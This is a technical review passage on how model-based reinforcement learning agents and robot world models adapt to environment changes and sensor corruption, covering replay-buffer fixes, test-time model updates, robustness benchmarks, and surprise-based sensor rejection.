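An agent's model may also have the old policy built into it, which happens when the model predicts several steps ahead from a single action. In the corridor, a two-step model would predict that going right from square 3 leads back to square 3, because the agent always used to turn round on square 4. Planning with that model would never find the route to the goal on the right. In the 2020 grid experiments, the LoCA regret was 1,680 steps for an agent with a one-step model, 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model.

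In Wan and colleagues' tests of simple agents, planning badly with a model could be worse than having no model. Sarsa(λ), which has no model, kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1, while the two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

The other two faults concern the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which an agent draws random samples to train its model. If the buffer is large, it still holds many examples of the old reward after the change. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average of the examples it sees. If a share s of its examples of T1 are out of date, it will predict

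4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s.

The predicted reward for T1 stays above T2's reward of 2 until fewer than a third of the examples are old. In a later experiment with a large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1, as it would if half of its examples were old. The old examples were correct when the agent stored them, but they now have the same effect as consistent errors, and the agent does not represent the possibility that the environment has changed.

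Emptying the buffer causes the opposite problem. When Wan and colleagues cleared it at the moment of change, DreamerV2 learned the new reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at T2. This catastrophic forgetting happens because training on one region changes weights that the network also uses for others.

Wan and colleagues built one agent that adapted, a version of Dyna, which updates its values with experience generated by a learned model. The agent's model was linear, and each of its features responded to only a few similar situations, so learning about one place barely affected the others. When they replaced the linear model with neural networks, the agent did not fully adapt with any buffer size or other setting they tried.

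### Forgetting only the old samples near new ones

An agent can discard outdated data without forgetting what still holds if it can tell which old samples a new one replaces. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) let each new sample replace the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood, whereas an ordinary buffer discards its oldest sample regardless of where it came from.

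A small network defined the neighbourhoods by representing each state as a list of numbers. It was trained on random moves the agent made at the start of training. This training pulled together the lists for states one action apart. It also pushed each state's list away from those of 128 other states chosen at random, until the squared distances added up to about a set total, β. When a new sample arrived, the agent found every stored sample whose starting state lay within a distance D of the new sample's. If there were at least N of them, it deleted the oldest. The settings were β = 10, D = 0.005 and N = 1 for Mountain Car, and β = 50, D = 0.05 and N = 10 for the arm.

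With this change, DreamerV2, PlaNet and a neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible performance in the second phase. On Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for T1 and still predicted the other rewards correctly. Since only the buffer differed, outdated data and forgetting must have held these agents back. Their planning was good enough for these tasks, but reaching a target with the arm takes only about 25 actions, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect longer tasks to require better planning.

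The method has to learn its neighbourhoods from random movement, which may not cover a complicated environment. The neighbourhoods then stay fixed, so they could become wrong if the effects of actions change. The method also treats all new data as correct. With N = 1, a single false reading replaces the only stored sample from that place and remains until the agent returns. The LoCA experiments didn't include false readings, so they didn't test this conflict between relearning quickly and rejecting errors.

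Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made the test harder in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one version, the rewards varied randomly around their averages. In another, the zone around T1 also became slippery after the change. Ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents failed again.

Their remedy divides the environment into regions by reward and gives each region its own part of the reward model and its own list of samples. In every test, the agents ended up with T1, T2 and everything else as the three regions. When a classifier flags a reward unlike any seen before, the agent clears that region's samples and retrains only the matching part of the model. These agents adapted much faster than those with local forgetting. But a single flagged reward clears a region's samples, so a faulty sensor could make the agent discard good data.

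Nobody appears to have published a LoCA test of DreamerV3 (2023) or its successor, Dreamer 4. The Dreamer agents in the 2024 study took their settings from the 2023 experiments, which used DreamerV2. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) abruptly changed the simulation around a trained DreamerV3 agent, but only to test whether the agent's prediction errors would reveal the changes.

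Related work suggests that the replay buffer remains a problem. An agent in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) still represented a new object poorly after observing it for tens of thousands of steps. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that sampling uniformly from the buffer can be a poor way to train Dreamer's world model and policy after a sudden change.

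### Updating the world model during use

LoCA agents have up to millions of steps to adapt. A robot that meets an unfamiliar object may have only a few dozen attempts, and engineers usually freeze its world model after training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for updating the model during use.

The world model encodes each camera image as a list of numbers z and predicts the next list from the current one and an action. The agent's goal is a picture of the desired result. The agent looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded goal, carries out the first few, and compares the outcome with its prediction. It then takes one training step to reduce

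the average of ‖predicted zₜ₊₁ − actual zₜ₊₁‖²

over its five most recent observations, and plans again. Only a small part of the network changes. The model returns to its original weights before each new task, so forgetting can't build up.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on pushing blocks of four shapes and tested it on three new shapes. Updating the model nearly doubled its success rate on the new shapes. In another test, they changed how a ball moved through a maze by cutting its mass to a fifth or making its speed decay 20 times as fast. The frozen model already did well, and updating it added between zero and six percentage points, often less than the uncertainty. In mazes with new layouts, updating the last block of the prediction network raised success from 49 to 55 per cent, while updating the first block raised it to 71 per cent.

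Updating the model also helped a lot without a shift, particularly after little training. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one shape succeeded with that shape 28 per cent of the time when frozen and 61 per cent when updated. A frozen model trained on 64,000 examples of four shapes succeeded with those shapes 54 per cent of the time. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making up for incomplete training, so the gains under shift are hard to attribute to recovery alone.

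Reducing prediction error has a weakness, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. Suppose a model of the corridor wrongly includes a wall between squares 4 and 5. The agent always goes left, every prediction it checks is correct, and training never removes the wall. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar address this in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (2026) with a method called OpTTA, which minimises

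prediction error + α × (average predicted distance to the goal).

The average covers the last 200 action sequences the planner considered. The second term makes the model more optimistic that these plans will work. The agent then either reaches the goal or finds that the plan fails, in which case the prediction term uses the failure to correct the model. The coefficient α starts at zero and grows, so that after 15 of the 30 planning rounds the second term affects the model's weights about 70 per cent as strongly as the first. The idea comes from an adaptive control method that Kumar and a colleague published in 1982.

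Mete and colleagues compared a frozen model, AdaJEPA and OpTTA, using the same starting positions, planner and trained model for all three. The table gives success rates in per cent when only the prediction network changed. The arm and two-room tasks used a different world model from the other tasks.

| Task and shift | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, no shift | 68.4 | 81.6 | 91.6 |
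| Pushing a block, corrupted images | 47.8 | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Pushing a block, one object turned red | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Pushing blocks of new shapes | 34.7 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Maze, lower mass or stronger damping | 85.6 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Reaching with an arm, corrupted images | 52.8 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Moving between two rooms, no shift | 93.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
| Moving between two rooms, corrupted images | 61.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 |

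The images were corrupted in seven ways, including blurring, speckling, darkening and shifting. Across all eight groups of shifts, including two not shown here, OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 points over the frozen model and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. When Mete and colleagues made the model pessimistic by reversing the sign of the second term, it did worse than AdaJEPA on both tasks they tried. This supports their view that optimism explains OpTTA's larger gains. OpTTA also didn't consistently predict the results of its actions better than AdaJEPA did.

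As in the AdaJEPA experiments, much of the gain appears even without a shift. On the block-pushing task, AdaJEPA gained 13.2 points with normal images and 10.4 with corrupted ones, while OpTTA gained 23.2 with normal images and 26.1 with corrupted ones (all calculated before rounding). Both methods still succeeded much less often on new shapes and corrupted images than without a shift.

OpTTA's average result for recoloured objects combines a large gain with a very small one. It raised success from 53.6 to 85.6 per cent when the pushing disc was red, but only from 16 to 18 per cent when the block was red. Wang and colleagues had also found little benefit for a red block, and suggest that the model uses colour to tell the block from a fixed marker of the same shape. If the model never learned another way to tell them apart, a few training steps can't make up for that.

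Neither study included an agent that had no world model but updated on the same observations. Their results therefore show that updating a world model is usually better than leaving it frozen, but not that agents with world models adapt faster than agents without them.

On the two-room task, both methods did slightly worse than the frozen model with normal images and three to four points worse with corrupted ones. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that updating does no harm when a model is already good. Mete and colleagues don't know why updating hurt performance. They also found that the best part of the network to update differs between tasks, so an engineer would have to choose it before knowing what will change.

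## World-model planners and direct policies under corrupted sensors and unfamiliar scenes

The experiments on updating a model during use compared planning agents only with one another. Robotics offers a closer comparison with systems that don't plan, because engineers now build both robot controllers that predict what the camera will show next and controllers that don't. In these tests, recovery means the share of tasks a robot still completes after conditions change, with no further training.

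### Controllers that forecast and controllers that don't

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Its developers usually start from a network that learned from pictures and text on the web. A world action model starts from a network that learned to generate video, and it predicts the next camera images as well as the next movement. Let hₜ be what the robot has observed up to time t and aₜ its movement. A vision-language-action model learns p(aₜ | hₜ). Some world action models learn the joint distribution p(hₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ), and others learn

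p(hₜ₊₁ | hₜ) × g(aₜ | hₜ, hₜ₊₁),

which means that they predict the next images and then work out which movement would lead to them. This is not the same as planning, because a world action model normally produces one forecast and one movement to go with it instead of comparing many candidates.

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds in two simulations, LIBERO-Plus (40 tasks for one robot arm) and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus (50 tasks for two arms). It changed one thing at a time. In the two-arm tests, for example, it moved the head camera up to 15 per cent closer and tilted it by up to five degrees, started the arms in unusual positions, or reworded the instruction. Other tests changed the lighting, recoloured the room, blurred or fogged the images, or scattered 3 to 15 irrelevant objects on the table. The table gives the percentage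 of tasks completed.

| Change | Two arms: LingBot-VA (world action) | Two arms: MOTUS (mixed) | Two arms: π0.5 (direct) | Two arms: X-VLA (direct) | One arm: Cosmos-Policy (world action) | One arm: GE-Act (world action) | One arm: π0.5 (direct) | One arm: X-VLA (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 65.6 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 98.1 |
| Camera position | 28.9 | 21.6 | 45.6 | 23.2 | 75.8 | 60.7 | 75.4 | 23.4 |
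| Starting position of the arm | 36.2 | 85.0 | 27.6 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| Wording | 87.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 81.7 | 77.4 | 85.6 | 75.7 |
| Lighting | 89.0 | 84.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Background | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 58.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Image noise | 80.9 | 43.1 | 64.9 | 49.7 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 62.7 |
| Objects on the table | 87.9 | 82.8 | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.7 | 71.8 |
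| Overall | 74.2 | 71.5 | 58.6 | 53.1 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 71.4 |

The world action model LingBot-VA came first on five of the seven changes in the two-arm tests. In the one-arm tests, the direct policy π0.5 had the best overall score among 12 models, with Cosmos-Policy second and GE-Act fourth. World action models did best with noisy images, possibly because they can predict clean ones. Cosmos-Policy often predicted a clean image of the moving arm from a noisy picture, but its forecasts became badly distorted with some unusual backgrounds.

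LingBot-VA did badly when the camera moved or the robot's arms started in unusual positions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on video helps little when the geometry of a scene changes. The results for starting positions may also depend on how a model represents movements. The three best models on the one-arm starting-position test, X-VLA, π0.5 and GE-Act, all output target positions for the hand instead of displacements. But LingBot-VA also outputs target positions, and it still failed most of the two-arm starting-position tests.

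LingBot-VA's lead over X-VLA under the seven changes comes largely from its higher starting score. Its success rate averages 71.6 per cent across the changes, 20.5 points below its score without them. X-VLA loses less, falling 14.3 points from 65.6 to 51.3 per cent.

No two of these models differ only in whether they forecast. LingBot-VA trained on 16,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robot, and π0.5 on robot recordings, captioned pictures and questions about images. Cosmos-Policy had no general robot training, only video pretraining and demonstrations of the tasks, yet it beat most direct policies. This supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that video pretraining can replace some varied robot data, and that varied data can replace an explicit forecast. The mixed designs fit this view. MOTUS combines a video network with a separate network for actions, while VLA-JEPA adds forecasting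 to a direct policy as an extra training objective. VLA-JEPA scored 77.9 per cent overall with one arm.

Software details matter almost as much as design. On one-arm tasks, the direct policy π0 scored 53.6 per cent overall in an earlier evaluation and 69.4 per cent when Zhang and colleagues reran it. Its score with a moved camera rose from 13.8 to 61.0 per cent. For the two-arm tasks, Zhang's team tuned π0.5 themselves but used the developers' released versions of the other three models.

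Models that forecast take longer to compute movements than π0.5, a direct policy. π0.5 computes a sequence of 50 movements in 63 milliseconds, while GE-Act takes 300 milliseconds for 36 and Cosmos-Policy takes 390 milliseconds for 16. LingBot-VA takes 5.2 seconds for 32 movements at the settings used for the two-arm tasks. Its faster settings for real robots take 0.48 seconds, but the robustness scores come from the slower settings.

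### Planners with a frozen model

Planners with explicit world models can be far more fragile. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal picture. LeWM and PLDM learned their own image encoders, while DINO-WM used DINOv2, a general-purpose image network with fixed weights. All three trained on the same expert demonstrations. To plan, the software sampled 300 movement sequences, predicted where each would lead, kept the 30 that ended closest to the goal, and sampled again around those, for 30 rounds.

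| Test condition | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations from expert demonstrations | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Situations from random movements | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Random movements, new background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Random movements, new disc colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Random movements, new block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Random movements, new disc size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Random movements, new disc shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
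| Random movements, new block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Nearly half of LeWM's drop in success came before the scene changed, when the starting positions and goals were taken from random movements instead of expert ones. A new background colour then cut its success rate from 50.8 to 6 per cent. LeWM coped with pale backgrounds, and also with green ones, perhaps because the target marker in its training scenes was green. The success rates for single changes are all multiples of two per cent, which suggests 50 attempts each, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better.

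Maes and colleagues compared prediction errors in successful and failed planning attempts, with 256 attempts at each of four levels of unfamiliarity, from training demonstrations to random movements in scenes with everything changed. Prediction error rose from level to level, but at each level the successful and failed attempts had largely the same range of errors. Mete and colleagues' optimistic method similarly raised success without consistently improving predictions. Planning needs a model that ranks movements correctly, so an error that shifts every candidate equally does no harm, while a small error about where the disc touches the block can ruin a plan. The planner also compares its predictions with an encoded picture of the goal, so accurate predictions won't help if the encoder misrepresents a red background.

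Maes and colleagues also trained a direct policy to imitate the same demonstrations. It solved 75 per cent of the familiar Push-T tasks, but they didn't test it on the changed scenes, so the study can't show whether planners are more fragile than direct policies.

### Which part of a planner copes with change

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared LeWM and DINO-WM with a planner that represents a scene as a few vectors, called slots, each standing for one object. In Push-T, recolouring the objects reduced the slot-based planner's performance least and DINO-WM's moderately, while LeWM's collapsed. New background colours reduced the performance of all three, LeWM's most. In a second task, where a simulated arm moves a cube, the slot-based planner and DINO-WM performed nearly as well under every change. A new floor colour or camera angle lowered LeWM's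 score to close to 48 per cent, the score for random movements.

The slot-based planner extracts its slots from the fixed features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Nazirjonov and colleagues therefore suggest that pretrained image features are the main source of robustness to changes in appearance, with or without slots. In the tests by Maes and colleagues, DINO-WM failed on four attempts in five even before the scene changed, which left little room for this advantage to show. But LeWM also compresses the whole image into one vector, in which a new background can alter everything at once, while the other two planners keep separate vectors for objects or patches of the image. Testing a planner that compresses pretrained features into one vector would help to distinguish the effect of pretraining from that of keeping separate vectors.

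All three planners failed when objects changed shape. A block with a new shape moves differently when the disc touches it, and features that identify a block in any colour don't capture how it will move.

Nazirjonov and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that change only a world model's representation. They kept the design of the prediction network and the planner fixed, and swapped in encoders saved at different stages of training. Success on Push-T rose with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, with a correlation of 0.96, until both levelled off. This shows that cleaner slots help planning in familiar scenes, but the experiment did not test them under a shift.

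### A new room

A model can also fail because the layout is new, even if the objects look and move as before. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained networks to predict the next state in small simulated worlds where several agents open doors in order, avoid collisions or take turns in a narrow corridor. The demonstrations mixed expert and random actions:

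P(action) = (1 − σ) × P(action | expert) + σ × P(action | random).

Raising σ from 0.01 to 0.99 cut the error in predicting adversarial agents by up to a factor of 100, because random actions show what happens when agents don't behave like the expert.

The benefit did not carry over outside the original layout. Ghosh ran the frozen models in rearranged layouts and divided each model's error by its error in the original one. The median ratio was 1.9 at σ = 0.01 and 5.3 at σ = 0.99. Part of the rise may come from a smaller divisor, because varied data should make a model more accurate in the original layout. In a control that kept the layout and changed only a rule of movement, the ratio stayed near 1.0, so Ghosh attributes the failures to unfamiliar coordinates. A changed rule adds little error when the model rarely has to predict its effects.

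Ghosh's main method also predicts each variable using only those that a search for causes had linked to it. With the same data, a network without this restriction usually did as well, and both got worse in rearranged rooms. The restriction roughly halved the error in one stretched layout that the agents could see only in part. A deliberately corrupted version of the restriction did worse than no restriction. No agent planned with these models, so the ratios measure how well the models predict, not how well agents would perform using them.

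### Rejecting sensor data that don't fit

Unlike a direct policy, an explicit world model predicts the current state before the sensor data arrive, so an agent can compare the prediction with the data. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra et al., 2025) introduces WISER, a method based on this comparison and built mainly for DreamerV3.

DreamerV3 keeps a summary hₜ of the past and uses it to predict a distribution p(zₜ | hₜ) over the current state zₜ. It then reads the sensor data xₜ and computes a second distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). Bayesian surprise is the divergence between them:

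surprise = KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ].

Surprise measures how far the data move the estimate of the state. Suppose the model predicts a 90 per cent chance that the lane ahead is clear. A camera image that raises this to 95 per cent has a surprise of 0.02 bits, and one that lowers it to 10 per cent has a surprise of 2.5 bits. In simulated driving and robot navigation, surprise rose steadily as Zollicoffer and colleagues added more noise to the sensors.

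If a vehicle has several sensors, WISER looks for the subset whose combined data cause the least surprise and ignores the rest. Six sensors have 63 possible subsets, so instead of testing them all, WISER first checks each sensor on its own and then checks whether the accepted ones are consistent with each other, according to the project page for *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. During training, the researchers switch off random sensors so that the agent learns to cope with missing ones.

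With a single camera there is nothing to switch to, and WISER follows a different procedure:

1. The model encodes the image without using its memory of the past, and reconstructs it. If the average difference between image and reconstruction is below a threshold, the agent uses the image. The threshold is five standard deviations from the average under normal conditions.
2. If the difference is too large, the model produces a cleaned version of the image, this time using its memory. The agent uses the cleaned version if that passes the same check.
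3. If it fails again, the agent ignores the image and acts on the predicted state.

Errors build up while the agent relies on predictions. When it accepts an image again, it therefore resets its memory to match.

In a driving simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the WISER agent with an ordinary DreamerV3, one that filtered its images, and one with a model designed to suppress noise. The WISER agent scored highest under all four kinds of corruption they tested on a four-lane road. Raising the share of corrupted images did more harm than making each corrupted image noisier, as one would expect if the agent can use predictions to fill short gaps in its input. With several sensors, the WISER agent kept more of its reward when up to five of them failed. Under random pixel noise, it matched an agent trained on such noise. The researchers didn't test what happens when all the sensors fail.

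They also applied the method to Cosmos Predict-2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, which continued a video of a robot pouring after they corrupted the input. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810. With the method, the score was near 0.81 for every kind of corruption, while the ordinary generator's scores ranged from 0.719 to 0.787. The score covers qualities such as consistency and smoothness, so the result shows that the video looked better, not necessarily that the predictions were more accurate. No agent acted on the predictions.

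### When a real change looks like a fault

WISER rejects data that are unlikely under its model, but real changes to the scene are unlikely too. An overturned lorry may produce as much surprise as a cracked lens. All the tests corrupted the sensors and left the road as the model had learned it, so rejecting surprising data was always right. The researchers describe their goal as recognising unreliable observations, which is only part of adapting to novelty.

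Agreement between sensors could help to distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the scene. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 moments, independently of the others, and a real obstacle appears once in 10,000. If the camera reports an obstacle and the laser scanner reports a clear road, a camera fault is likely. If both report an obstacle, the chance of a double fault is one in a million, so a real obstacle is 100 times as likely. Fog that blinds both sensors would weaken this argument. But a rule that picks the least surprising subset of sensors could drop both the camera and the scanner, which provide the best evidence that the change is real, and keep a positioning sensor that can't detect obstacles. The rule tends to keep sensors that carry no information because their readings are never surprising. Engineers can limit this by listing sensors that the agent must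 always use.

The single-camera check has a different weakness, because its first step ignores the past and measures only whether an image resembles the training images. A car that suddenly swerves into the lane should pass if the training data contained similar cars. An image from a camera stuck on an old frame would also pass, while a strange but real object might fail.

Agents that relearn quickly, such as those with Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' replay buffer, instead trust every new observation. Neither approach has been tested on a mix of faulty sensors and real changes. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent that rejects too many observations should act cautiously, for example by pulling over. This limits the damage from either kind of mistake, but only where stopping is safe.

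### Searching for the model's mistakes

Planning can amplify a model's errors, because the search picks whatever looks best, including options that look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose a taxi planner compares 100 routes. Ninety use well-known streets and take 20 minutes, as the model predicts. The other ten use streets missing from the training data and take 30 minutes, but the model's estimate for each is independently 15 minutes too long or too short, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of the ten looks like a 15-minute trip is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The planner will therefore almost always choose a 30-minute route, although the model is exactly right about 90 routes and right on average about the others. A policy that copied experienced drivers would take 20 minutes.

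With only one unfamiliar route, the planner would go wrong half the time, and a wider search that includes more such routes makes errors more likely. The Push-T planners evaluated 9,000 movement sequences for each plan. An agent that updates its model will learn from a bad trip, but one with a frozen model will repeat the mistake the next day.

Maes and colleagues give a likely example. TD-MPC2, an agent that combines a world model with a learned policy, solved only 12 per cent of Push-T tasks after training on fixed demonstrations, while the imitation policy solved 75 per cent. They suspect that TD-MPC2's policy "fooled" the predictor by proposing actions unlike those in the data, and a plot of the agent's internal states shows them drifting away from the demonstrations. The same software did well on other tasks where it could collect its own data. Two other planners, LeWM and DINO-WM, did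 beat the imitation policy on Push-T.

One remedy is to charge the planner for entering unfamiliar states. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the states in DINO-WM's training data. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the planner minimises

distance to the goal + w × (sum of reconstruction errors along the route).

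They tested this on simulated robots trained on small amounts of random movement. The penalty reduced the final distance from the goal by 7 per cent when pushing small particles, 27 per cent for a rope and 42 per cent for a cloth. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because each averages five scenes and uses the weight w that worked best for that task on those same scenes. With w at 0.125 instead of 0.25, the particle task went worse than with no penalty.

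Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states. This bias is useful when the model's predictions about those states are wrong. But if a familiar bridge is closed and the only open route is new, the penalty on unseen states pushes the planner towards the bridge.

### Predicting where a model will go wrong

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied predictions that look convincing but differ from what actually happens. They trained a 350-million-parameter video model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure. The image encoder can misread a scene before any prediction starts, for example by drawing the walls of a training maze in place of those of a new one. The model can ignore the agent's actions and still predict a plausible video. Long predictions can also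 drift into impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They then looked for warning signs that need no knowledge of the true outcome. One is the change in a predicted state ẑ when the model turns it into a picture and encodes that picture again:

u = ‖ẑ − encode(decode(ẑ))‖.

A predicted state that matches nothing the encoder has learned should come back altered, which is one sign of a bad prediction. A second sign is how much a prediction changes while the model is still refining it, and a third is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. All three rise when a scene contains a lot of motion, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the usual amount of motion. On 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each measure's correlation with how badly the prediction failed was about 0.8 in absolute value.

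In the tasks the researchers mapped, errors clustered in places that the training data rarely covered. Part of the problem was uneven data, since the 20 largest tasks supplied 26 per cent of all frames and the 20 smallest 0.7 per cent. Further training that sampled tasks equally improved predictions and made the model respond more to actions. This is better evidence that coverage matters than the maps alone, because the researchers changed the sampling themselves.

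The warning signs can also guide the collection of new data. For ten tasks the model had not been trained on, Hansen and Wang collected 50 attempts per task in several ways, retrained the model on each set, and planned with it. A random agent scores 0.118 on their 0-to-1 scale.

| Data for retraining | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
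| Actions that the model predicts badly | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Collecting data where the model was weak worked almost as well as using expert data. This agent visits unfamiliar states to improve the model for later use, while the planner with a penalty avoids them when a task has to succeed now.

Retraining on random actions greatly improved the predictions but lowered the planning score from 0.276 without retraining to 0.228. Before retraining, the predictions were 12.5 decibels less accurate than repeating the last frame, and afterwards they were 2.7 decibels more accurate. The drop in planning score could be chance, since there were only three attempts per task. But it fits the weak link between prediction error and success on Push-T, and Hansen and Wang point out that tasks use a much narrower range of states than the environment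 contains.

The experiments covered only simulated tasks with clean images and leave open whether the results hold for real robots with noisy sensors. A damaged camera could well produce the same warning signals as a gap in the data. If so, an agent that sought high values of those signals would collect examples of the fault.
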